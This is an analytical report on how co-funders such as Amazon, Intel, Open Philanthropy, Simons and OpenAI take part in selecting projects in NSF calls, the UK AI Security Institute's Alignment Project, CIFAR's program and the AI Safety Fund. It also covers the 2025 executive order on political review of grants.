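Until 2025, career civil servants made most of these decisions at NSF, since program officers and division directors both hold career positions, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes. Executive Order 14332, which President Trump signed on August 7, 2025, gave political appointees a role by requiring each agency to have senior appointees review new calls and discretionary awards for consistency with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Senior appointees include presidential appointees and non-career members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top rank of managers (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

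Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. Under the order, reviewers' recommendations must not be "ministerially ratified, routinely deferred to, or otherwise treated as de facto binding". Jesus Soriano, an NSF program officer who leads the agency's staff union, responded that NSF's merit review was established by law and that the agency had built it over 75 years. The order doesn't plainly contradict the merit review rule, which never made scores binding. NSF program officers could already depart from reviewers' ratings, but the order changes who may do so and on what grounds.

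NSF's staff memorandum *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) describes the agency's procedure. After a division director agrees to an award, the Chief Science Officer must sign off to ensure "alignment" with the order before the recommendation goes to the grants office. This instruction appears in a passage on conference grants, but NSF wrote that the sign-off was "still required for award recommendations", which suggests a wider practice.

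Most of the memo deals with a separate problem. NSF had lost staff and had a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown, so it reduced the amount of review that a proposal needs:

| Step | Earlier practice | From December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per full proposal | At least three, with written reasons for any exception | At least two |
| Reviews by NSF staff | Did not normally replace outside reviews | One may count toward the two if the search for outside reviewers fails |
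| Panel discussion | Program officers could decline low-scoring proposals without it | They can also recommend awards without it |
| Panelists' right to request discussion | Panelists could ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer had set aside | No such right |
| Conference proposals | Outside review above $100,000 | Outside review above $200,000 |

NSF can make exceptions for large investments such as research centers. It also told program officers to request changes to a successful proposal only when the funding decision or legal compliance required them. This gives a co-funder less opportunity to reshape a project through NSF after selection.

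The order also affects NSF's guide for applicants. NSF postponed a new edition until the White House had revised the government-wide grant rules, according to Health Research's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed that revision in May 2026 together with 41 agencies, including NSF. Under the proposal, political appointees would have to apply the principle that "discretionary awards must, where applicable, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Agencies could also end a grant whenever they judged this to be in their own interest. A political appointee would also review each funding call before publication, according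 to the American Council on Education's *Summary OMB Federal Financial Assistance Regs* (2026).

The rule is not in force because Congress blocked it in a stopgap budget law that the President signed on September 2, 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The American Institute of Biological Sciences warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that the block expires on December 11. The executive order doesn't depend on the rule, as NSF showed by applying the order in 2025.

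NSF had meanwhile drafted new grant rules along the lines of OMB's proposal. Knott's *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (2026) reports that NSF withdrew that part of the draft in the fall of 2026. According to comments by the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB (2026)), NSF plans to return to the matter only after the government-wide rules are final. NSF's leadership is also unsettled. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that the acting head will leave at the end of the year and that the Senate is unlikely to vote on a director before the new Congress.

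### What the changes mean for a co-funder

A donor that gives money to NSF and takes no part in selection relies on expert review to spend it well. Suppose reviewers and program staff choose ten projects, and an appointee rejects two because they don't fit the President's priorities. NSF can then fund two projects that the experts ranked lower, or fund only eight. The donor has no vote on this, and if its gift was unconditional, it probably has no right to a refund. If the donor made separate awards instead, it could fund the two rejected projects itself.

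This risk is greater for some subjects than others. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) lists "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among examples of wasteful grants and criticizes NSF for funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion. A new program on bias, like Fairness in AI, might have trouble passing a review based on those priorities. Research on whether an autonomous vehicle's software fails safely seems less at risk.

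Having fewer expert reviews can help a co-funder that advises early, although the same reforms can weaken one that stays in the background. When a proposal gets two reviews instead of three, each makes up half of the written advice rather than a third. If outside reviewers can't be found, the program officer responsible for the proposal may write one of the two reviews and then make the recommendation. The outcome then depends more on what that officer believes about the field, so a co-funder that has spent months discussing the topic with the officer could gain influence without any role in selection. The shortage of staff probably adds to this effect.

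More reviewers may also come from companies and investors. In December 2025 the National Science Board recommended drawing experts from more industries and from venture capital, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*. The board also wanted NSF's awards to follow national priorities more closely. A wider search for industry experts would make co-funders' employees more obvious candidates, though the board did not propose seats for co-funders specifically.

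### The British rules

British law deals more with who may receive public money than with who may judge applications. Under a common grants standard, government departments normally hold a competition, check the recipient and sign a written agreement. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 applies when public money gives an enterprise an economic advantage that could affect competition, investment or trade. The public body must then test the subsidy against seven principles, including whether it is proportionate to a specific policy objective. Subsidies totalling up to £315,000 per enterprise over three financial years are exempt from most of these requirements.

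Under the act, a start-up that sells AI safety tools is acting as an enterprise, but a university that does research for open publication usually is not. The act therefore mainly affects whether the UK AI Security Institute can pay a company, and on what terms. It has no rule on who scores applications, so it did not stop the institute from letting each funder in the Alignment Project use its own criteria.

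## What US National Science Foundation calls say about their co-funders

US law lets NSF decide how involved a co-funder may be in choosing projects, as long as federal officials award the federal money. NSF usually records its decision in a role clause, the passage in a call that sets out what a co-funder may see, do or decide. These clauses vary widely. NSF gave Amazon no access to the proposals, for example, but let the chipmaker Intel run its own review.

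The table compares five programs. Three of them, Fairness in AI, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and ReDDDoT, are also in the list of main programs. The 2023 call for the National AI Research Institutes program offered $16 million to $20 million per institute. Machine Learning for Wireless Networking Systems has little to do with AI safety, but it shows how large a company's role can be. NSF (2019) planned to spend $9 million on 10 to 15 projects in it, with Intel as its partner. A dash means that the passages on partners do not cover that point.

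| Program and co-funder | May observe review | May see proposals | May see reviews | May decide awards | May join projects | Receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI, 2019: Amazon | No | No | No, only counts of ratings | No | As advisers, on request | Its own, not NSF's |
| Fairness in AI, 2021: Amazon | No | No | No, only counts of ratings | No | As consultants, on request | Its own, not NSF's |
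| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023: Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Yes | Yes | Yes, without reviewers' names | No | No | Information from NSF's |
| ReDDDoT, 2024: five foundations | "Do not intend to" | Information on those in contention | Yes, without names | No | – | – |
| AI Institutes, 2022 and 2023: companies | No | Finalists in their theme | Finalists' only, without names | No, but may comment | – | Annual reports |
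| AI Institutes, 2023: Simons Foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes, without names | Recommends jointly with NSF | – | – |
| AI Institutes, 2023: federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes, without names | Join the discussion of recommendations | Yes, after the award | Yes |
| Wireless networking, 2019: Intel | Runs its own | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" | Recommends jointly with NSF | Yes | Its own |

A co-funder's share of the money does not predict its role. Amazon planned to pay about half of Fairness in AI but had no access to the review. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, planned to pay half of one theme in the institutes program and recommended awards together with NSF. Open Philanthropy paid about a quarter of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and could watch the whole review. The method of payment does not predict the role either. Amazon, Intel and Simons all paid grantees directly,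 but their roles differed.

### Amazon's part in Fairness in AI

In the 2019 call, NSF promised Amazon only three figures from the review: the number of proposals, the number of organizations that submitted them, and the number of proposals in each rating category. These figures could help Amazon decide how much to give. If reviewers rated 30 proposals highly and the budget covered nine, Amazon would know that more money could pay for more good projects, though it would not know what any of the 30 were about.

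Amazon had much more contact with researchers once NSF had chosen them. It could require phone calls, meetings, on-site reviews and reports in its own format, and NSF could join the calls and meetings. NSF did not give Amazon the reports it received from grantees, and it planned to instruct grantees not to give Amazon confidential information. Amazon researchers who advised a project could take on its students as interns, but they were not to "control or direct the research". Grantees could turn down the advice and any software or computing power that Amazon offered.

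These promises only partly protect grantees. NSF left each funder to manage its own agreements at its discretion, and the call does not explain what would happen if Amazon became unhappy with a project. A researcher who depends on Amazon for much of their budget has a reason to keep the company satisfied.

Amazon also gained rights to the results. Grantees had to release their code under permissive licenses, which let a company build it into its own closed products. NSF ruled out "copyleft" licenses unless both funders agreed to an exception. Those licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Researchers who patented an invention had to give NSF and Amazon a free license to use it.

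The yearly meeting in Seattle gave Amazon another way to meet the funded teams. Each team had to budget for sending someone, and industry representatives could attend. These visits are valuable to a company that hires AI researchers, even if they don't change the research.

By 2021, NSF had tightened several of these terms but kept the same clause on review:

| Subject | 2019 call | 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
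| People who work or consult for Amazon | No restriction on who could lead a project | Could take part only through a primary post elsewhere, and only in that capacity |
| Software from Amazon | Amazon could supply prototypes and products | Amazon could refer grantees to publicly available software |
| Information for Amazon | Only what grantees meant to share widely | Only what grantees meant to share publicly |
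| Meetings | Two a year, one of them in Seattle | Up to two a year, one of them "likely" in Seattle, or online |

The only significant change NSF listed from the 2020 call was a lower budget range for projects, so some of the tightening may date from 2020. The tightening followed criticism of Amazon's role in 2019, but NSF gave no reason for it in the call.

### Foundations as observers

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had wide access to the review but little contact with grantees. The National Science Foundation wrote that the two funders would "only observe" the review of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but gave them access to proposals, unattributed reviews and summaries of panel discussions. It did not limit this access to finalists, so they could presumably read the losing proposals. It also barred their staff from taking part in proposals, even through letters of support.

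The five foundations behind ReDDDoT had a more distant role. NSF wrote in *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024) that it "may" share information about proposals under consideration, along with unattributed reviews or panel summaries, "as appropriate". This wording lets NSF decide what the foundations see. The foundations would take no part in merit review and did not "intend" to observe panels, though this wording does not bar them from doing so.

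Free riding may explain why five foundations accepted less access than Open Philanthropy had, since each would have paid for its own observer but all five would have shared the benefit. They may also have trusted NSF. The agency opened a second round in April 2025, with $12 million for about 31 awards in the same three technology areas, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2025).

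### Comments from companies on the finalists

Under the 2023 call for the institutes program, the National Science Foundation (NSF) kept its company partners, Capital One and Intel, out of review panels. After the review and before recommending an award, the program officer could show a company the files on the finalists in the theme it sponsored. The files could include proposals, unattributed reviews, panel summaries and material from video interviews with the applicants. The company could then give feedback, which NSF would treat as "input" to its recommendation.

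The right to comment on finalists probably gives a co-funder more influence than the right to observe the review silently. Open Philanthropy's observers could hear a panel favor a project they thought useless, and the clause gave them no way to respond. A company in the institutes program did not observe the panel, but it could tell NSF which finalist it preferred before NSF decided. NSF planned only one institute for materials research and two or more for "Strengthening AI". If reviewers found two finalists about equally good, a company's opinion could decide which of them got up to $20 million. NSF did not have to follow the feedback, and a list of awards would not show whether it had.

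Industry partners could also join later site visits led by NSF staff. These visits might form part of the annual review that an institute had to pass to receive its next year of funding.

The preceding call, with deadlines in 2022, had the same clause on companies. It also let applicants put trade secrets in a separate document that neither reviewers nor funding partners would see. This matters when a sponsor reads proposals, because the sponsor may compete with firms that work with the applicants.

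The 2022 call also helps explain how NSF reconciles such gifts with its statute, which requires donations "without restriction". UIDP, a membership organization that works on university-industry partnerships, reports in its slides *Industry-Government Joint Solicitations* (2022) that the companies promised "annual unrestricted donations" for institutes in selected themes. IBM's money was for the cybersecurity theme. So NSF called a gift unrestricted even though the call named the theme it would support. This fits the looser reading of the statute but does not prove that a court would accept that reading.

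### Joint selection with Simons and Intel

The Simons Foundation had more say than any company in the institutes program. Simons and NSF each intended to provide up to $20 million for up to two institutes on AI for astronomy. Simons program directors could attend panels and read the proposals and reviews. They then discussed the results with NSF's program directors "to reach concurrence", and the two groups jointly recommended projects. Each successful applicant also had to submit the proposal to Simons, which would review it under its own policies and the law on private foundations.

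NSF and Simons had to agree on the recommendations, so either could in practice block a project. Simons could do this without a formal veto over NSF's money, because an institute it rejected would have lost half its planned funding.

Public co-funders also had different degrees of influence. In the 2022 call, the Department of Agriculture's research funding agency could choose among the reviewed proposals according to its own priorities and manage the awards itself. Other federal agencies could observe the review. By 2023, NSF was also including its agency partners in discussions about which projects to recommend.

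Of the co-funders, Intel had the largest role, in the wireless program. NSF and Intel each reviewed the proposals, Intel internally, and could exchange reviews. A working group with members from both then recommended projects. NSF's division directors and grants officers kept their usual authority over the agency's money, but Intel helped choose which projects were recommended to them. Either funder could also give a project extra money without asking the other to match it.

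After selection, Intel could pay its own researchers to join university teams, although placing them on campus required the grantee's consent. It could also appoint a senior researcher to help with "day-to-day leadership" and hold calls with each team every month or two. NSF had already provided for Intel researchers in residence in a 2016 call for proposals on wireless networks.

An earlier program gave Intel some influence before researchers had settled on their projects. The Computing Community Consortium (2014), which represents computing researchers, described a workshop for 20 to 30 participants in a joint program on the security of cyber-physical systems (physical equipment that software controls). NSF staff were to choose the workshop's mentors, who would help participants develop project ideas, "in collaboration with partners from Intel". A funder that helps choose the mentors can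 affect what people propose, even if it has no vote on the proposals.

NSF issued the Intel and Amazon calls in 2019, and its computing directorate was involved in both, so it had no general rule that year that kept companies out of selection. The research subjects may explain why the terms differed. Intel stood to gain from better wireless networks, so its interests largely matched NSF's. Research on unfair AI could embarrass Amazon, which gave NSF a good reason to limit the company's role. By that logic, an AI developer that helped NSF pay for safety research should expect terms closer to Amazon's. NSF has continued to work with Intel on hardware. Its *Addressing Systems Challenges through Engineering Teams (ASCENT)* lists the company as a funding partner for research on semiconductor packaging in fiscal year 2025.

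### What a funder gains without a vote

Access to a review gives a funder information that would be hard to collect alone. If 100 teams apply and NSF funds 11, a funder with full access can read the 89 rejected proposals and the expert opinions on each. It learns who wants to work on the subject, which ideas several teams share and where reviewers see weaknesses. A foundation with its own grant program could then approach some of the rejected teams, although NSF did not state in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call whether its partners could use proposals this way. Amazon had no such opportunity because it learned only the winners' names.

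A funder can also use the information to check the agency's work. Panel summaries show whether reviewers took the program's special criteria seriously, and comparing reviews with awards shows how often program officers departed from the reviewers' advice. If the funder dislikes what it sees, its leverage is its decision about the next gift. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had two deadlines under a single call, so Open Philanthropy could learn a good deal from the first round, but the topics and criteria for the second were already public.

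Observers might affect a panel just by being there. Unattributed reviews hide reviewers' names, but someone who attends a discussion can usually tell who is speaking. NSF recognized this in the astronomy theme, where it required Simons staff to keep reviewers' and panelists' identities confidential. AI safety is a small field, and some reviewers may hope for a grant from the observing foundation and so speak more kindly of projects they expect it to like. There is no direct evidence that this happened in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and a reviewer might equally feel freer to be frank in front of an observer with no vote.

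Applicants have a similar incentive. They knew from the 2023 call that Open Philanthropy would have access to their proposals. A researcher who also wanted money from Open Philanthropy could write one proposal for both readers and give more space to the problems the foundation cares about. The foundation could therefore influence proposals without speaking to anyone. Amazon could not influence applicants this way because NSF had promised not to show it the proposals, but applicants still knew that Amazon would help fund the winners.

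Reports arrive after the grantees are selected, so they are mainly useful for later decisions: they can help a funder judge whether the program worked and which teams deserve further support. Amazon could ask questions while the work was under way through its own calls and site reviews, which Open Philanthropy could not do through the reports it received from NSF.

### Who wrote the calls

The clauses on co-funders' roles cover who may read, judge and pay for proposals, but not who chose the call's topics, drafted its text or approved it before publication. NSF's statement that Amazon "will not play a role in the selection of proposals" could be true whether Amazon wrote much of the call or none of it. The same applies to the promise that Open Philanthropy would only observe.

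The list of people applicants may contact is one clue to whether a co-funder helped shape a call. For the wireless program, NSF listed four Intel employees alongside five of its own staff under the heading "Cognizant Program Officer(s)". For the astronomy institutes, it named a Simons employee among the people who could tell applicants whether an idea fit the theme. People who answer such questions have to interpret the call, and probably know it well enough to have worked on it. NSF listed only its own staff as program contacts for Fairness in AI, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and ReDDDoT. That is weak evidence that NSF controlled those texts, since a co-funder can comment on a draft without later answering applicants' questions.

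The wording of the Fairness in AI calls also suggests that Amazon at least approved the text, since NSF wrote that "NSF and Amazon expect" a range of disciplines to contribute. Amazon almost certainly supplied the first-person description of the company near the end, which in the 2019 version includes the words "we employ" and a reference to "the most customer-centric company in the world". This passage has no effect on the research, but it shows that NSF was willing to print a partner's words in a federal call.

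The Amazon call's ban on copyleft licenses suits a technology company, but NSF may have proposed it. NSF used nearly the same paragraph in the Intel call a few months later, and it looks like standard language for partnerships with companies. A term that favors a co-funder is therefore poor evidence that the co-funder wrote it.

People who arrange these partnerships discuss how they write joint calls. UIDP put the "process for developing & issuing a joint solicitation" on the agenda of its 2022 session. The slides cover budgets, intellectual property and the form of each company's contribution, but they do not describe that process.

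The best evidence would be the agreements between NSF and its co-funders, along with drafts of the calls. An agreement could show whether a co-funder had the right to approve the call and what it could do if NSF changed the text. The calls for Fairness in AI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems summarize the partners' roles but don't reproduce the agreements, and it is unclear whether NSF has published any of them.

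## How the Alignment Project and other coalitions divide decisions

For each program, NSF wrote a clause setting out the role of a named partner. In the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead gave every coalition member the same general right to judge applications and did not record which members used it. AISI did publish a detailed account of what its own staff would do, and they handled nearly every step before the final choice.

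### The first round, step by step

AISI opened the round on July 30, 2025. The table combines the procedure in AISI's application guidance with its answers to applicants' questions.

| Step | Planned timing in 2025 | Who carried it out | Stated rights of co-funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and background checks | After the September 10 deadline | AISI's project team | Remove applicants that fail the checks |
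| Review of expressions of interest | Results by September 17 or 18 | AISI research sponsors | None |
| Revision of shortlisted proposals | Until October 15 | Applicants, each with an assigned sponsor | None |
| Assessment of full proposals | October and November | A panel without the sponsors | Review and score by their own criteria |
| Funding decision | November 5 to 19 | A Selection Board | None |
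| Funding agreement | Within two weeks of receipt | "The funder(s)" and the host institution | Be a party to the agreement |

The expression of interest gave applicants 500 words for the problem and their approach to it, 500 for results and timing, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also had to choose the area of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda that their proposal mostly addressed. Sponsors judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether the work would produce clear, usable results) and the team's capacity. AISI told applicants that a proposal had to pass all five tests. AISI also decided whether borderline topics were within scope, so a strong proposal could fail immediately for being out of scope, whatever another funder thought of it.

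The timetable left one week between the deadline and the results. More than 800 applications arrived, or about 160 for each working day of that week. Sponsors could have started reading early applications before the deadline, and AISI set the timetable before it knew how many there would be. Still, a co-funder with a small staff would have struggled to assess the whole pool itself. Most members probably saw no more than the 101 proposals that AISI's researchers had shortlisted. If so, AISI controlled the agenda in Romer and Rosenthal's sense.

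Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks revising their proposals with a sponsor, who was an employee of the lead funder. Sponsors advised on scope, aims, methods, risks and budget, and finally checked that each application met the project's standards. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its team also helped applicants sharpen their "theory of change", the argument for how their research would lead to safer AI. Applicants could presumably turn down the advice, but sponsors knew what the lead funder wanted. No other coalition member had a chance to shape proposals comparable to the lead funder's.

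AISI then kept sponsors off the assessment panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the risk that they would argue for projects they had helped to write. It also did not let them tell applicants the result. This separation makes the contest between applicants fairer but does little to limit AISI's influence on the research, because the proposals already include the sponsors' advice.

The body that made the final decisions is harder to identify. AISI called it the "Selection Board Panel" in one answer to applicants and a "review committee" in another, and later wrote of "expert reviewers and a moderation board". These could be different names for the same group. AISI did not state whether co-funders had seats on the deciding body. A seat would probably give a co-funder more influence than the right to submit scores, since its holder could join the discussion and respond to objections.

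### A shared pool and possibly separate choices

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its guidance that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that funding decisions would follow from "this review(s)". That wording would let a funder replace AISI's criteria with its own. In reply to an applicant's question, however, AISI wrote that "certain funders" might apply "additional scoring methodologies", which would only let them add to AISI's criteria. The second reading is more likely, because AISI also required every successful proposal to pass its own five tests.

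AISI did not explain what effect a funder's score would have. Suppose the panel gives project A nine points and project B seven, while one co-funder gives A four and B nine. If the board averages the two scores, B beats A by 8 to 6.5, and the co-funder has changed the choice for the whole coalition. If each funder decides only for its own money, the co-funder pays for B and another member can still pay for A. Joint scoring therefore lets a funder hurt the chances of a project it dislikes, as well as help one it likes, which is all it can do when funders decide separately. Joint scoring could also give a small funder as much weight as a large one, unless the board weighted scores by contribution.

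Letting each funder decide separately might change little, because AISI can offset a co-funder's choice by moving its own money. A co-funder changes the outcome only if it funds work that AISI ranked too low to fund or that AISI's rules bar it from funding.

Canada's contribution is the clearest sign that funders chose separately. The Government of Canada (2025) valued the coalition's initial £15.9 million at C$29 million. At that rate, Canada's C$1 million was worth about £550,000, or 2% of the later total of £27 million. Canada nevertheless reserved all of it for research in Canada. Brooks counts the four projects it funded as part of CIFAR's own AI safety program, bringing that program to 16 projects. But this accounting doesn't prove that CIFAR selected the four separately. CIFAR may have picked them from AISI's shortlist, or AISI's board may have chosen its winners and charged the Canadian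 ones to the Canadian contribution.

Someone will also have to decide how long the four Canadian projects last. Each receives C$165,000 for one year and may get a second. Funding all four for two years would cost C$1.32 million, more than Canada pledged. Unless CIFAR finds more money, at least one project cannot have a full second year. Whoever decides will have a year of results to go on, much more than the reviewers had in 2025.

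### Grants, investments and the right to publish

Applicants stated on the first form what kind of organization they worked for, and this determined which funders could pay them. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that investments in companies would follow the "standard venture capital model", but it had not yet settled when investors would make their offers.

Venture investors almost have to use their own criteria. A mathematical proof that anyone can use for free may be excellent alignment research, but it is a poor investment. A tool that monitors AI systems for paying customers may be a better investment, even if an academic panel finds it less original. The companies in the pool therefore faced a commercial test that the universities did not, and they could also be subject to extra terms set by the coalition's members.

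AISI told applicants that it would settle any restrictions on publication case by case, based on the funding source and the type of project. It expected normal grant reporting rules to apply in most cases, but investors might want to protect commercial or sensitive information. It advised researchers to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results.

AISI did not rule out a funder's right to approve publications. Some safety research may be worth holding back, such as a paper that explains how to get around a model's safeguards, but the same right could let an AI company delay findings that embarrass it. In its program with Amazon, NSF partly addressed this problem by requiring grantees to release their code. A researcher in the Alignment Project had to ask about such terms and probably couldn't change them, since AISI described the funding agreement as "typically not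 negotiable".

Grantees own what they invent, but they must grant "the Alignment Project" a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others. It is unclear which member of the coalition holds this license. If AISI does, it could allow companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to use a grantee's method without paying. Amazon got a similar benefit at NSF through a license in its own name. A company that builds AI systems might contribute to gain access to the results, even without influence over what researchers study.

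### OpenAI's late contribution

OpenAI announced its $7.5 million contribution on February 19, 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety*, 2026). The timing supports the company's claim that it did not "influence the existing process", at least regarding the agenda.

AISI published its research agenda and criteria in July 2025. OpenAI could have affected the topics only through talks with AISI long before its contribution became public, and there is no public evidence of such talks. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, by contrast, were already members when applications opened, but whether either commented on the agenda beforehand is unknown.

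OpenAI's statement is less clear about who chose the extra projects. The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33. These figures are rough because the totals may include computing credits and investments, but they suggest that money added later paid for a large part of the portfolio.

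AISI could have used OpenAI's contribution to fund the next projects in its own ranking, or it could have shown OpenAI the reviewed proposals and let the company pick a dozen. In the second case, OpenAI would have chosen a fifth of the projects but could still say that it had not influenced the existing process, because the review was over. OpenAI's statement also describes AISI as "well positioned to direct alignment funding at this scale", which suggests that the company left the decisions to the institute. But AISI's guidance gave every funder the right to score applications, and there is no public record that OpenAI waived it. A list showing who funded each project would resolve most of this uncertainty.

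OpenAI may also have had little wish to change the selection. It wrote that it wanted outside researchers to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including some that would matter if today's main methods stop working. It named complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the fields the project covered. A funder that already likes a program can influence the field just by making that program larger, and OpenAI helped a government research agenda reach more people without editing it.

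Renaissance Philanthropy is a member of the coalition and also helps administer OpenAI's grant. Administering a grant can include holding the money, checking recipients, signing agreements and making payments, but OpenAI did not specify which of these Renaissance would do. If Renaissance signs the agreements, some researchers would have contracts with it rather than with AISI or OpenAI. This would put some distance between OpenAI and the researchers it funds, but it would not settle who selects them, because an administrator needs instructions about whom to pay.

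### The second round

The UK government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer expected to hold one that year. OpenAI could have had more influence on that round than on the first, because it would have been a member from the start and AISI would have had a reason to keep a funder that had paid a fifth of the total.

AISI gave no reason, but its figures suggest the money may have run out. In February it described £27 million as the total funding available from all partners. According to a later statement on the website, the first round alone awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. If both statements are accurate, the first round used all the funding the coalition had announced, and a second would have needed new pledges.

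Staff time could be another reason. AISI's researchers had worked with 101 shortlisted applicants for several weeks and expected to hold monthly calls with the funded teams, which is about 720 calls a year for 60 projects. AISI may also have changed its priorities, or some members may have declined to contribute again. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

No direct successor to the Alignment Project is known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects to run "further academic grant programs", which could mean smaller schemes without the investment route for companies. Its first program, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on the wider risks of using AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. AISI says its Challenge Fund of March 2025 offered up to £200,000 per project for work in line with its "strategic focus areas". Programs like these give AISI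 a good alternative if it can't agree terms with co-funders, though it may still need their money to offer grants of up to £1 million again.

### Canada's separate program

CIFAR's program shows how a government can set research topics and leave the choice of projects to someone else. At the Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, the National Research Council, a government body, carries out projects that the government directs. CIFAR, which calls its program the institute's "independent scientific research engine," funds projects that researchers propose. CIFAR receives its money through a contribution agreement with the government (Law360, *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*), and its program is worth C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

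The government's priorities reach applicants through the call for proposals. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) offered researchers in the social sciences and humanities up to C$70,000 a year for two years. CIFAR was "particularly interested" in the Canadian institute's priority areas, including AI alignment and synthetic content (text, images or sound made by AI). Every applicant had to explain how their project addressed these areas, although CIFAR also welcomed other topics.

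The scoring rules gave the priorities less weight. CIFAR's Research Council and outside experts judged proposals with the following weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential impact on society | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

The Canadian rules gave no separate points for fit with the government's priorities, though reviewers could consider it when judging significance or impact. AISI required every application to be relevant to the Alignment Project's objectives. The Canadian rules therefore leave more room for a good proposal on an unexpected subject.

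The government has some role in CIFAR's decisions. The Research Council, whose general role is to advise CIFAR on the program, includes representatives of the National Research Council, CIFAR and Canada's three national AI institutes, according to Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*. CIFAR also relied on an outside document for its first priorities. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (CIFAR, 2024) names an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as CIFAR's "initial roadmap".

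Joining the Alignment Project moved part of this program onto an agenda that AISI had written. AISI determined what researchers could propose to study, though Canada still determined which country's researchers got its money. In early 2025, Lowey reported that CIFAR's program would focus first on known and emerging risks rather than on the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. The program awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects that year, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The coalition then added four projects on alignment. Canada had already listed alignment as a priority, so this was not a big change of direction, but it shows that the lead agency in a coalition can also influence the minority funder.

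### A fund without a government

The AI Safety Fund shares several backers with the Alignment Project, but no public agency runs it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the philanthropists Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Together they committed over $10 million. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models.

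The funders chose the main subject before anyone could apply. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies wrote that the fund would mainly support ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. They also saw it as part of their promise to the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, was to administer the fund with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies.

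The AI Safety Fund excluded research on models that companies had not yet deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This favored work on the companies' existing products over theory about future systems. The fund awarded its first-round grants to researchers it had approached, without an open competition.

Later calls were open. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) invited proposals on AI agents, with grants of up to $500,000 for at most a year. It described the fund as "independent of its funders" and said that criticizing those funders would not rule out an award. AISI's guidance made no such promise and gave funders a right to score proposals. But the fund's promise covered only the treatment of applications, and the companies had already helped to decide what the fund was for.

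The separation between the fund and its backers then weakened. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund's management. An association founded by four of the funders now runs the program, despite the promise that the program would be independent of them. The change came between the January 2025 deadline for proposals on AI agents and December, when the Forum named 11 grantees from that and related calls. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose them from over 100 proposals, and they received more than $5 million in total. It is unclear whether Meridian had selected them before it handed over the fund.

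The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security, and it now decides which obstacles those are. In the Alignment Project, a company that wanted a different agenda had to persuade a government institute with its own researchers and grant schemes. The AI Safety Fund has had no such institution between the companies and the applicants since Meridian left.

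## How tracks, examples and priority documents steer applicants

Whoever writes a call for proposals can divide the money into sponsored tracks, give examples of suitable topics, or require every applicant to cover certain points. They can also refer applicants to a priority document, which is a research agenda or list of problems to address. A co-funder would need a different kind of access to use each method, and some methods would leave much clearer evidence of its influence than others.

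### Sponsored tracks in the AI institutes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) calls its tracks "themes". In its 2023 call for the National AI Research Institutes, it offered three, and every applicant had to choose one as the proposal's main theme.

| Theme | Partners and their commitments | Institutes planned | New institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Astronomical Sciences | Simons Foundation: up to $20 million, half the cost | Up to two | Two in 2024 |
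| AI for Discovery in Materials Research | Intel: part of the cost | One | One in 2025, led by Cornell University |
| Strengthening AI | Capital One: part of the cost of one institute. Defense Department and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): no commitment, but could add money during review | Two or more | One in 2025, led by Brown University |

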